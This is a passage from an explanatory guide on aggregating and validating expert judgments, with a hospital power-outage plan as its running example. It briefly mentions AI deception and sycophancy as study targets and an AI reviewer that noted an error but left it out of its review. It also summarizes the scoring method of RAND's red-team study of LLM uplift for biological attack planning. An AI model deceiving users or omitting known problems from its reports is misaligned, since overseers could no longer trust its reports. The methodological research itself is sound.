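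*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers remove disagreement from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, keep disagreement from beliefs and experience as information, and work out where their task falls between the two. The distinction is sensible, but a single task can contain both kinds of disagreement, as the boundaries scores probably do. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) more cautiously avoids assigning variation to either category in advance.

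Keeping the individual scores and the experts' reasons takes the managers almost no work. They should describe a difference as one of values only if the experts give the same answers a month later, agree on what the plan proposes and what would happen if the hospital followed it, and still would not choose the same plan.

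## Combining several experts into one result

Suppose the managers have corrected every slip, reworded the rubric and given everyone the same facts, and four experts still score a plan 2, 2, 9 and 9. The mean and median are both 5.5, which suggests a middling plan, although none of the experts thinks it is one. If they disagree about whose treatment a hospital should stop first, 5.5 doesn't estimate anything. If they had scored the plan 5, 5, 6 and 6 and differed only by chance, 5.5 would probably be closer to the plan's quality than a typical expert's score.

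### What averaging removes

Say that each expert's score is the plan's true quality plus an error, and that the errors have a standard deviation of *s*. If the errors of any two experts correlate at *ρ*, the average of *k* scores has an error with a standard deviation of

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *k*)

More experts shrink only the second term under the root. The table shows the result when *s* is 1.5 points.

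| Number of experts | Error of the average, independent errors | Error of the average, errors correlating at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

In the last column, the error never falls below 0.95, however many experts the managers recruit. Three experts with independent errors give a more accurate combined result than a hundred who share part of their error.

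A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for some panels. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts, who had estimated quantities whose true values were known or later learned by the analysts. He worked out where each true value fell within each expert's expected range. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts on the same panel. At that level, even an unlimited number of experts is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 / 0.39). Rating a plan is a different task, so the hospital's figure could be higher or lower. Either way, a fourth power engineer would probably add less than a nurse or a fuel supplier who knows enough to judge the plan.

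### Mean or median

Five planners score a plan 2, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The mean is 6.4 and the median is 7. If the planner who gave the 2 skipped a page, the median is the better summary because one outlying score hardly affects it. But perhaps this planner was the only one to notice that the fuel trucks and the night shift use the same bridge. In that case, the median discards the most important finding, and the mean reflects it only by being 0.6 lower. The managers should examine the bridge problem before they choose how to combine the scores.

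The mean and median give similar results when experts' errors are small and symmetrical. With three experts, the median is the middle score and ignores how far away the other two are, so the mean usually makes better use of a small panel.

### Adjusting for strict raters

The engineer's scores for Plans 1 to 6 averaged 4, and the whole panel's averaged 5.67. The managers could add 1.67 to each of her scores to match the panel's average. This adjustment can affect a ranking only when different people score different plans, but it is harder to make in that case because her average would also be low if she received weaker plans.

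The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates the quality of the plans and the severity of the raters together. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets it out, with plans here in place of the people taking a test, the model is

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = plan quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

*P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives score *k*, and the step difficulty is how hard it is to get from *k* − 1 to *k*. Suppose a plan has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the step from 2 to 3 has a difficulty of 0.5. For an engineer with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is −0.5, so the odds of a 3 over a 2 are 0.61 to 1. If she gives one of those two scores, the probability that it is a 3 is about 38 percent. For a planner with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1 and the probability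 is 73 percent. Software estimates these values by finding the ones that best fit the scores, but it needs overlap between raters. If the engineer and the planner have no plans in common, and no third rater links them, it is impossible to tell whether the engineer is strict or her plans are poor.

The same method can place models and people on one scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) did this for hate speech ratings and found that every LLM it tested flagged content more readily than the median human rater.

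The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays the same throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that both assumptions can be unrealistic. For example, of the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, Psychiatrist C was by far the strictest on boundaries and the most lenient on harm, so a single correction for C would have made one set of scores worse. Extended models allow severity to vary, but they need more ratings because they estimate more quantities. This kind of adjustment may also improve the results very little, as happened with the Norwegian grant reviews.

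### Delphi and the RAND/UCLA method

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the *Delphi method* in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agreed. As *The PHEM-B toolbox*, a guide for health economists, describes it, each expert first answers alone. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, for one or more further rounds. The organisers combine the answers from the last round mathematically. The experts need not meet, so a senior physician cannot dominate the discussion. But the summary can anchor the experts' later answers, so it should include reasons as well as numbers.

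In the 1980s researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles adapted Delphi to decide which patients should have a given medical procedure when clinical trials did not cover their case. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, explain the steps:

1. The organisers review the research and write a list of specific cases, such as a patient with severe angina and two diseased arteries.
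2. Each expert privately scores every case from 1, where the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms.
3. The experts meet for a day or two. Each sees the spread of scores and their own, but not who gave the others.
4. They discuss the cases on which they disagree, and can split or reword a case if they turn out to have been imagining different patients.
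5. They score every case again, alone.

The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding, so the moderator does not push for consensus. For example, cardiologists may favour widening an artery from inside while heart surgeons oppose it, and no rewording will remove that difference.

The method's most useful feature is its rule for turning the panel's ratings into a verdict. A procedure is "appropriate" if its median rating is 7 to 9, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6 and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. However, if at least three members of a nine-person panel rate it from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9, the panel disagrees and the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median. Suppose nine planners score a hospital plan 2, 2, 2, 2, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 9. The median is 7, which would be enough for approval on its own,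 and the mean is 5.6. Under the rule, the result is "uncertain, with disagreement", and only this result would alert the managers to the split.

The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Fitch and colleagues describe a 12-person panel in which six people scored a case from 1 to 3 and the other six from 6 to 8. Only two of the higher scores reached 7, so the rule found no disagreement. A newer test takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the scores and compares it with a limit:

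limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the midpoint between those percentiles from 5)

Here the percentiles were 2.3 and 6.0. The gap of 3.7 exceeded the limit of 3.63, so the panel did disagree under the newer test. The label "uncertain" is also ambiguous, because it covers both a panel that unanimously gave a 5 and one that split in two. The managers should always publish the spread with the label.

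### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA method (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts first investigate a question and answer it privately. They then discuss the evidence and what the words in the question mean, and answer privately again. A formula combines their answers. Researchers used IDEA to score ideas in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which aimed to identify important developments in that field. Participants proposed the ideas themselves. To keep peer pressure from distorting the scores, they scored anonymously in both rounds and were not asked to agree.

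Experts can also use the protocol to estimate quantities, such as the number of days the fuel will last. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. Averaging these numbers, like averaging 2, 2, 9 and 9, can give a result that no expert believes. Suppose one expert is nearly certain that the fuel will last 2 to 4 days and another that it will last 8 to 10. Averaging their limits gives a range of 5 to 7 days, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a distribution with two peaks, with half the probability around 3 days and half around 9.

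*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* notes that the protocol recommends averaging the experts' limits because this is simple, but that pooling their distributions may perform better. Evidence from 33 studies with known answers supports pooling. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that averaged limits were so overconfident that a standard statistical test rejected them in 18 of the studies.

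### Cooke's classical model

The methods so far give each expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how much they know. Analysts mix the questions they care about with *seed questions* from the same field, choosing ones that the experts can't already answer but the analysts can, or soon will. At the hospital, these might include how many litres of diesel a nearby clinic burned in its last 48-hour test, or what share of nurses reached work during the floods of a particular year.

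For every question, the expert gives three numbers that the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively. The analysts then calculate two scores.

*Calibration* measures whether the truth falls where the expert said it would. Over ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have, on average, 0.5 true answers below their range, 4.5 in the lower part, 4.5 in the upper part and 0.5 above. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a tally at least as far from those averages as theirs.

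*Information* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Suppose the plausible answers to a question run from 0 to 100 and the engineer gives 20, 50 and 80. Her numbers split the plausible range into four intervals, each with a probability *p* and a share *r* of the range. Her information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *r*), which is 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.2) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.3), or 0.23. The physician, who gives 40, 50 and 60, scores 1.15. The planner, who gives 45, 50 and 55, scores 1.76. Suppose these are also their averages over all ten questions.

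| Expert | Answers below, lower part, upper part, above | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 62% |
| Physician | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 38% |
| Planner | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

The weights are proportional to the products, except that an expert whose calibration is below a cut-off gets zero weight. Software chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. Here that cut-off excludes the planner, whose confident ranges missed the truth six times out of ten. If the engineer puts the chance of the fuel road closing for three days at 30 percent, the physician at 20 percent and the planner at 5 percent, the weighted result is 26 percent. Equal weights would give 18 percent.

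The model is for quantities and probabilities, and nobody can write a seed question for "feasibility from 1 to 10". It can still help with scenarios. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used it to weight experts' estimates of price changes under each scenario. Where no seed questions exist, Bayesian truth serum is meant to reward informative answers. None of these weights should settle a question of values, because skill at estimating diesel consumption gives the engineer no special authority over who loses dialysis.

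### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. In their 2017 paper, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when both were tested on the seed questions that had been used to set the performance weights. In an earlier set of studies, performance weights did better in 44 of 45. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such comparisons favour the method because they judge it by its own formula and on questions it has already used.

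A fair test of the weights needs questions that weren't used to set them. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage in a later analysis of 40.

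Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against his method, and his coin example shows why. One expert thinks a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, and another thinks 20 percent. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the panel's forecast is 50 percent. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads scores four times as high as the other on the remaining tosses and gets 80 percent of the weight. The panel's forecast for heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, but the toss it must predict is the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weighted panel scores badly on every toss.

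Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be about one in a thousand. But the average advantage was much smaller on new questions. The combined score was 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. On new questions, the performance-weighted panels were also *less* well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and they scored higher only because their ranges were much narrower. A hospital that mainly fears surprises might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

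Cooke has a stake in the result, and this test still uses his scoring formula. A different measure gives some independent support. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74 percent of predictions on held-out questions. The 75 million predictions reused the same few hundred questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

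Pooling experts' distributions may matter more than weighting the experts by performance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared three ways of getting a single best estimate. Pooling the distributions with equal weights was 46 percent better than combining the experts' best estimates directly, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65 percent. Most of the benefit was therefore available without seed questions, as long as the experts gave ranges.

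The weights are unstable. In one study with 23 seed questions, removing a single question could change an expert's weight from 77 percent to anything between 41 and 100 percent. Cooke calculates that with only five seed questions, an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the true value 60 percent of the time has a 24 percent chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague. With ten questions, the chance falls to 14 percent.

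Ten related seed questions may provide less information than ten independent ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the calibration score assumes independent seed questions, although analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. If all ten of the hospital's questions concerned one freak storm, a single surprise could make a well-calibrated expert miss most of them. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score wrongly rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts, compared with an intended rate of 5 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

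For the hospital, a sensible default is to pool the experts' distributions with equal weights. If the managers can write at least ten varied seed questions, they can also calculate performance weights and see whether the result changes. If it does, they should test both sets of weights on held-out questions, because equal weights did better on average in four of the 33 studies, whatever share of the questions Colson and Cooke used to set the performance weights.

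### Does discussion help, or only produce conformity?

Suppose three experts score a plan 4, 7 and 8, talk it over, and then score it 6, 6 and 7. The average is 6.33 both times. The panel looks more certain after the discussion, but if the plan deserves a 4, the average is still 2.33 too high. Discussion improves the result only if it moves the average closer to the truth, and a smaller spread is no evidence that it has.

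*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* supports discussion by citing research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped to develop IDEA, reports that groups using the protocol predicted fairly accurately which research findings would replicate. This is encouraging because the predictions could be checked against real outcomes, but the result reflects the whole protocol, not just discussion. Private rereading can also improve ratings, as it did for the main rater of the LMCA arguments.

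Other evidence suggests that experts conform when they discuss their judgments. Reviewers at machine learning conferences agreed more with others on their committee after discussing a paper, but discussion hardly increased agreement between two separate committees reviewing the same papers. If discussion had uncovered facts about the papers, the committees should have converged too. Experts do not always conform, though, since months of argument about AI risk changed the views of two opposing camps very little.

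The managers also cannot assume that a panel in agreement is right. Across Cooke's 40 panels, an expert's calibration had, on average, almost no relation to how much their ranges succeeded and failed on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges. The experts who agreed most with the others tended to be the better ones in panels that were well calibrated overall and the worse ones in poorly calibrated panels.

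The managers could test how discussion affects their own panel. They plant a flaw in one plan, such as a pump that needs mains power, and have a large group of planners score the plan privately. A random half then discuss the plan while the other half only reread it. If more people notice the flaw after discussion than after rereading, discussion has spread knowledge. If discussion brings the scores closer together but doesn't help more people notice the flaw, the planners have mostly learned what everyone else thinks.

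### RAND's red-team study of 2024

Experts sometimes have to score plans that no one is allowed to test. RAND (2024), which studied whether access to an LLM helped teams plan a biological attack, is still a useful historical example of how to score such plans.

Four biology experts and four security experts judged the plans. Each scored biological or operational feasibility from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for one without any. They first scored privately, then met for two days. For each plan, the lowest scorer spoke first, then the highest, then the rest, and everyone submitted a final score.

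RAND combined the two feasibility scores with a *geometric mean*, the square root of their product. A plan scoring 9 and 1 gets a 3, while an ordinary average would give it a 5. This makes sense when a plan needs both parts to succeed, and the hospital could combine its fuel and staffing scores the same way.

Among the 12 main teams, those with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). With so few teams, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

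The scoring also had weaknesses. The score descriptions were out of order, with a 6 meaning "minimal adjustment" and a 7 "moderate adaptation". The meeting lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference between the groups. This may be because the experts pointed out real flaws to one another, or because the harshest critic always spoke first. One additional team's plan got the highest score of all, but the experts did not discuss it at the meeting, so its score is not comparable with the others.

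Later studies have relied less on experts' opinions of written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports mixed results from a randomised trial that observed what novices could do in a laboratory with and without LLMs. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices mainly on computer-based tasks with answer keys. RAND has since studied, for the UK AI Security Institute, how much AI adds to the abilities of less skilled people in cyber operations (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Observed performance is much stronger evidence about the steps that researchers can safely test, but experts still have to judge whether someone could put all the steps together.

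### When to publish more than one number

A single number is a fair summary when the experts were estimating the same thing and their remaining differences look like chance. Otherwise, the managers should publish something else.

| What the managers find | What they should publish |
|---|---|
| Scores scattered around one value | The mean, its margin of error and the number of experts |
| Different forecasts of a checkable event | The pooled distribution, with each expert's forecast kept for later scoring |
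| One low score based on a specific flaw | The result of checking the flaw, before any average |
| Two or more camps, for reasons nobody has established | The full distribution of scores |
| Camps that agree on the facts and want different things | A separate verdict for each outlook |

For the last row, the managers need several experts with each outlook, and the experts need to state their outlook before they see the plans. Otherwise, anyone could sort the scores into high and low groups afterwards and invent an outlook to explain each.

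A decision is still possible when the experts' verdicts are kept separate. If the experts who would protect dialysis score Plan X at 2 and Plan Y at 6, while those who would protect surgery score them 9 and 7, then X averages 5.5 and Y 6.5. The separate scores also show that both groups could accept Y, which is not visible from the averages alone. If no plan is acceptable to both groups, the hospital's board has to decide which patients come first, and it should do so openly rather than leave the choice to whoever happened to be on the panel.

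## Testing whether the ratings are valid when outcomes are missing

However the managers combine the experts' scores, they end up with a claim such as "Plan C is the most feasible of the six". To check it directly, they would have to cut off the hospital's power for a week, once for each plan. They can instead test other things that should be true if the scores measure feasibility. For example, the experts should score Plan C lower if someone removes the fuel supply from it.

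Psychologists have the same problem when they measure traits such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced *construct validity* for attributes that no single criterion can define, and asked whether a pattern of evidence supports interpreting the scores as measures of the attribute. Samuel Messick later named two main threats. A measure may leave out part of the construct, such as when a rubric omits how the parts of a plan depend on one another, or it may be affected by something irrelevant, such as the plan's length. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of both threats in experiments on AI tools. A tool may raise people's scores only on the part of a task that it makes easier, or only by making their writing more fluent.

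In 2013 Michael Kane described validation as an argument with several steps. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* lists four steps, and the table applies them to the hospital.

| Step | What the managers have to show | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A score reflects the faults and strengths of the plan | Planted flaws, degraded copies |
| Generalisation | Other experts would score this plan and similar ones in much the same way | Reliability |
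| Extrapolation | Plans with higher scores would work better in a real power cut | Known groups, partial outcomes |
| Decision | Choosing by score serves the hospital better than choosing some other way | A comparison with the current plan, and the cost of a mistake |

High reliability supports the second step but not the third. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI systems have given little attention to construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends turning a broad concept into a precise one before designing any measure. For the hospital, "feasible" could become "keeps every ventilated patient alive for seven days with staff and suppliers the hospital already has". The managers can then tell which changes to a plan should change its score. *Position* (2025) requires the score to change in those cases, because a measure is valid only if differences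 in the attribute cause differences in the scores.

### Planted flaws

Suppose the managers collect 40 plans that specialists have already checked. They plant one serious flaw in each of 20 plans, such as a water pump with no backup supply, and leave the other 20 unchanged. The panel flags 14 of the flawed plans and 5 of the clean ones. Its *sensitivity*, the share of flawed plans it catches, is 14 / 20, or 70 percent. Its *specificity*, the share of clean plans it passes, is 15 / 20, or 75 percent. The managers need both figures, because a panel that flagged every plan would have a sensitivity of 100 percent. Because the sample has only 20 flawed plans, the 95 percent confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 46 to 88 percent.

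In this test, 14 of the 19 flagged plans were flawed. Flawed plans may be rarer in real use, and then a flagged plan is much less likely to be flawed. If 10 plans in every 100 have such a flaw, the panel will flag about 7 of them and miss about 3. It will also flag 22 or 23 of the 90 clean plans, so only about a quarter of the flagged plans will be flawed.

The experts should also say what is wrong with each plan they flag. They objected to a quarter of the clean plans, so they probably objected to some of the flawed ones for reasons unrelated to the planted flaw. If they did so at the same rate, they found about 12 of the planted flaws and flagged the other 2 plans for unrelated reasons.

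Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, found that people were much better at noticing an error than at identifying it. Their five datasets contain correct and flawed solutions, with experts' notes on the errors, in subjects that include medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. In one programming task, people with coding expertise read an argument about whether a program worked and judged whether its verdict was right. They were correct 92 percent of the time, but their explanation of what was wrong with a bad argument matched the reference explanation in only 60 percent of cases. When the argument reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the match fell to 26 percent. In some of these mismatches, both explanations may fairly describe the same error. Still, the hospital should include a few plans that recommend the right amount of fuel based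 on a wrong calculation, since an expert who agrees with the amount may not check how it was calculated.

The medical dataset used real mistakes by an older model, GPT-4, on exam questions that Recchia and colleagues chose mostly because the model got them wrong. An individual clinician caught 71 of 160 wrong answers (44 percent) and accepted 57 of 62 correct ones (92 percent). The clinicians could search online and typically spent 29 minutes on a question. Most had trained in Britain and the exam was American, so a few of the "errors" may be differences in national practice. Even so, this suggests experts can miss more than half of the mistakes in fluent, plausible answers.

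Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The one clinician who answered all of them then agreed with the model 58 percent of the time, down from 69 percent, and matched the answer key more often. The other clinicians, who had each answered a share of the questions, did not change detectably. The managers should therefore not tell the panel how many flaws were planted, because they may then measure how the panel performs when it is unusually suspicious.

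It is hard to plant flaws subtle enough to make a useful test. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the first version's errors too easily, so the researchers had to delete passages as well as alter them. In a hospital plan, a wrong number of litres is much easier to catch than a failure to say who refuels the generator at night. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also included clean papers to measure false alarms, which the psychology test did not. It put four errors in each altered paper and acknowledges that a blatant error could distract a reviewer from a subtle one, so it is safer to plant one flaw per plan.

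Even a reviewer that notices a flaw may not report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best, a small specialised model, mentioned the error in 27 percent of its reviews. In some of its failures, the model had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. The hospital should ask its experts for every problem they noticed, not just the ones that decided their score.

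If the panel does well, the managers can conclude only that it usually finds flaws like those they planted. Whoever plants a flaw has to know that it is one, so the test can never include a mistake that the whole field makes. A physicist in 1880, for example, would not have planted the aether as a flaw, because physicists then believed it existed. A poor result supports a firmer conclusion, since a panel that misses a pump without power can't vouch for the safety of any plan, however closely its members agree.

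### Known groups and degraded copies

In a *known-groups* test, evaluators compare items that they have reason, apart from the ratings, to expect to differ in quality. The managers could mix ten plans by first-year students with ten by people who have run a hospital through a long power cut. If the panel doesn't prefer the experienced group's plans, either the ratings are poor or experience helps less than the managers assumed.

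Success is harder to interpret because the experts' and students' plans also differ in style. Experienced planners use the right jargon, and the panel may be responding to that. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the labels in five public datasets for testing LLM judges, using only surface features of the answers. The predictions matched 55 to 67 percent of the labels, while random guessing between two answers would match 50 percent. The managers can run a similar check by sorting the 20 plans by word count. If word count separates experts from students as well as the panel does, the panel's success is not evidence that it can judge the quality of a plan.

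A *degraded copy* avoids the problem because it is the same plan with one thing made worse. Evaluators already use such copies to check rubrics, as FinProBench did. The managers can add a degraded copy to the test of writing style, in which random groups of planners score differently worded versions of one plan. Making the plan worse should lower its average score, while harmless rewording should not change it.

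Chen and colleagues used this design on seven LLM judges that decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A harmless edit changed the wording or the order of clauses. A harmful one made the claim too broad (a method tested in one river basin was said to work "in all basins") or too strong ("may improve" became "substantially and consistently improves"). Human annotators decided which edits made a claim worse. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 percent of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of harmful ones. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim broader than edits that made it stronger.

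The 31.9 percent depends partly on where Chen and colleagues drew the line between verdicts, because a judge could lower its score without crossing the line. They drew it so that the judges would be steady under harmless edits, which also makes the judges less likely to change their verdicts after harmful ones. Evaluators need to see this trade-off, because a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly steady but can't detect harmful edits. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a similar split in a study of 102 cases. The study passed every check using identical copies but failed both strict tests of whether the verdicts were useful.

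If scores fall after harmful edits and don't change after harmless ones, the managers know that the panel responds to the features the harmful edits changed, but not yet whether it gives those features the right weight. If scores don't fall when an edit removes the fuel from a plan, the managers should stop using them as evidence about fuel.

### Criteria that should differ

When experts score a plan's fuel and staffing separately, each score should depend on the part of the plan it rates. Some correlation between the two is reasonable, because a careful planner will probably do both well. A very high correlation may come from the halo effect, where an expert's overall impression of the plan influences both scores. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a check for this kind of overlap in its rubric for judging AI safety studies.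 A study should distinguish what it measures from similar behaviours, for instance deliberate deception from a habit of telling users what they want to hear, and its results should agree with other measures of the same thing.

To apply both requirements, the managers need at least two experts to score perhaps 50 plans on both criteria. Suppose the engineer's fuel scores correlate at 0.5 with the physician's fuel scores, but at 0.8 with the engineer's own staffing scores. The scores then depend more on which expert gave them than on which criterion was scored, so having separate boxes for fuel and staffing in the rubric has not prevented the halo effect.

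Low correlations can mislead as well, because random error weakens them. Say the engineer's fuel scores correlate at 0.6 with the physician's staffing scores, and the two sets have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities estimates the correlation without the noise:

0.6 / √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.93

The criteria looked fairly distinct only because the scores were noisy.

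A correlation of 0.93 between the fuel and staffing scores could mean that the experts can't tell the two apart, or that good plans tend to be good at both. To find out which, the managers can have the experts score copies of the plans in which only the fuel section has been made worse. If the staffing scores fall as much as the fuel scores, the managers should publish one overall score instead of two. If only the fuel scores fall, they can use the separate scores to decide which section to rewrite.

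### Consistency

The hospital's panel also gives probabilities, and those have to obey some rules whatever happens. Let A be "the region loses power for more than three days within five years", and let B be "the fuel road floods during that power cut". A and B together can't be more likely than A alone:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose the planner gives A 20 percent and "A and B" 25 percent, because the flood makes the story easier to imagine. If he treated those figures as fair prices, someone could sell him a ticket for 25 cents that pays a dollar if both happen, and buy from him a ticket for 20 cents that pays a dollar if A happens. He would then lose at least 5 cents whatever happened. If both events happen, the two payouts cancel out, and if only A happens, he owes a dollar on top of the 5 cents. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) explains that anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability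 is open to a sure loss like this. People break these rules in predictable ways, for example by giving three or more competing explanations probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

Most experts would spot the rule if they answered both questions together, so the managers can ask a random half of a large group about A and the other half about "A and B". If the average for "A and B" is higher by more than chance would explain, the group is inconsistent.

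ACCoRD, part of Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this idea to questions that have no agreed answer, in subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. It puts related questions to separate copies of the same model and tests whether the probabilities or preferences they give are consistent. Models generated almost 14,000 of these tests, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked by hand. In August 2026, even the highest-scoring models were well below perfect consistency. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default.

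Consistency would be more useful if it also predicted accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether it does, using ten kinds of check on models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model, and accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The table shows how strongly inconsistency and Brier score were correlated across forecasters for two of the checks.

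| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The first check was a good guide to accuracy, but the second was unreliable. Part of the relationship exists because better models are better at most things. Errors on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate.

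Later studies mostly found that consistency and accuracy are loosely correlated. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found a positive correlation across models in stock market forecasts. *Latent Coherence* (2026) first separated lasting inconsistency from variation caused by rewording a question, and found that large inconsistencies were associated with inaccurate answers within each of seven models. In *JevBench* (2026), the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across 21 models was 0.64, with some striking exceptions. One small model scored higher on consistency than a much larger one (69.6 against 64.1), although it answered only 56 percent of questions correctly and the larger model answered 82 percent correctly.

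A judge can be consistent while ignoring the question. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50 percent passes several of their checks, including the one in the second row of the table. A judge can also pass every check and still be wrong. A planner who assigns 2 percent to A and 1 percent to "A and B" has made no logical mistake, but if the true figures are 20 and 10 percent, the hospital will buy far too little fuel.

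If a panel fails a consistency check, at least one of its numbers must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Few other tests in this field prove an error so clearly. Passing the check rules out one kind of mistake.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Some methods score each expert against the other experts instead of against an outcome. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. Suppose the managers ask 100 planners whether the bridge is Plan C's weakest point. 30 percent say yes, and the planners had predicted 15 percent on average (the method uses the geometric mean). Everyone who said yes gets an *information score* of

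ln(actual share / predicted share) = ln(0.30 / 0.15) = ln 2 = 0.69

Seventy percent of the group said no, compared with a prediction of about 85 percent, so those who said no get ln(0.70 / 0.85), or −0.19. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. A planner who has noticed the bridge will take that as a sign that others have too, and will expect planners who missed it to underestimate how many noticed it. She should therefore expect her honest answer to score best. This reasoning assumes that the planners start from the same background beliefs and treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Prelec's proof also assumes a very large group, though later researchers have designed versions of the method for small groups.

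There is some evidence that the Bayesian truth serum makes people more honest. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third were invented. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented ones, and people whose pay depended on their score made fewer such claims. But people can be honest and still be wrong. If every planner sincerely believes that the bridge can't flood, the method will reward none of them for being right.

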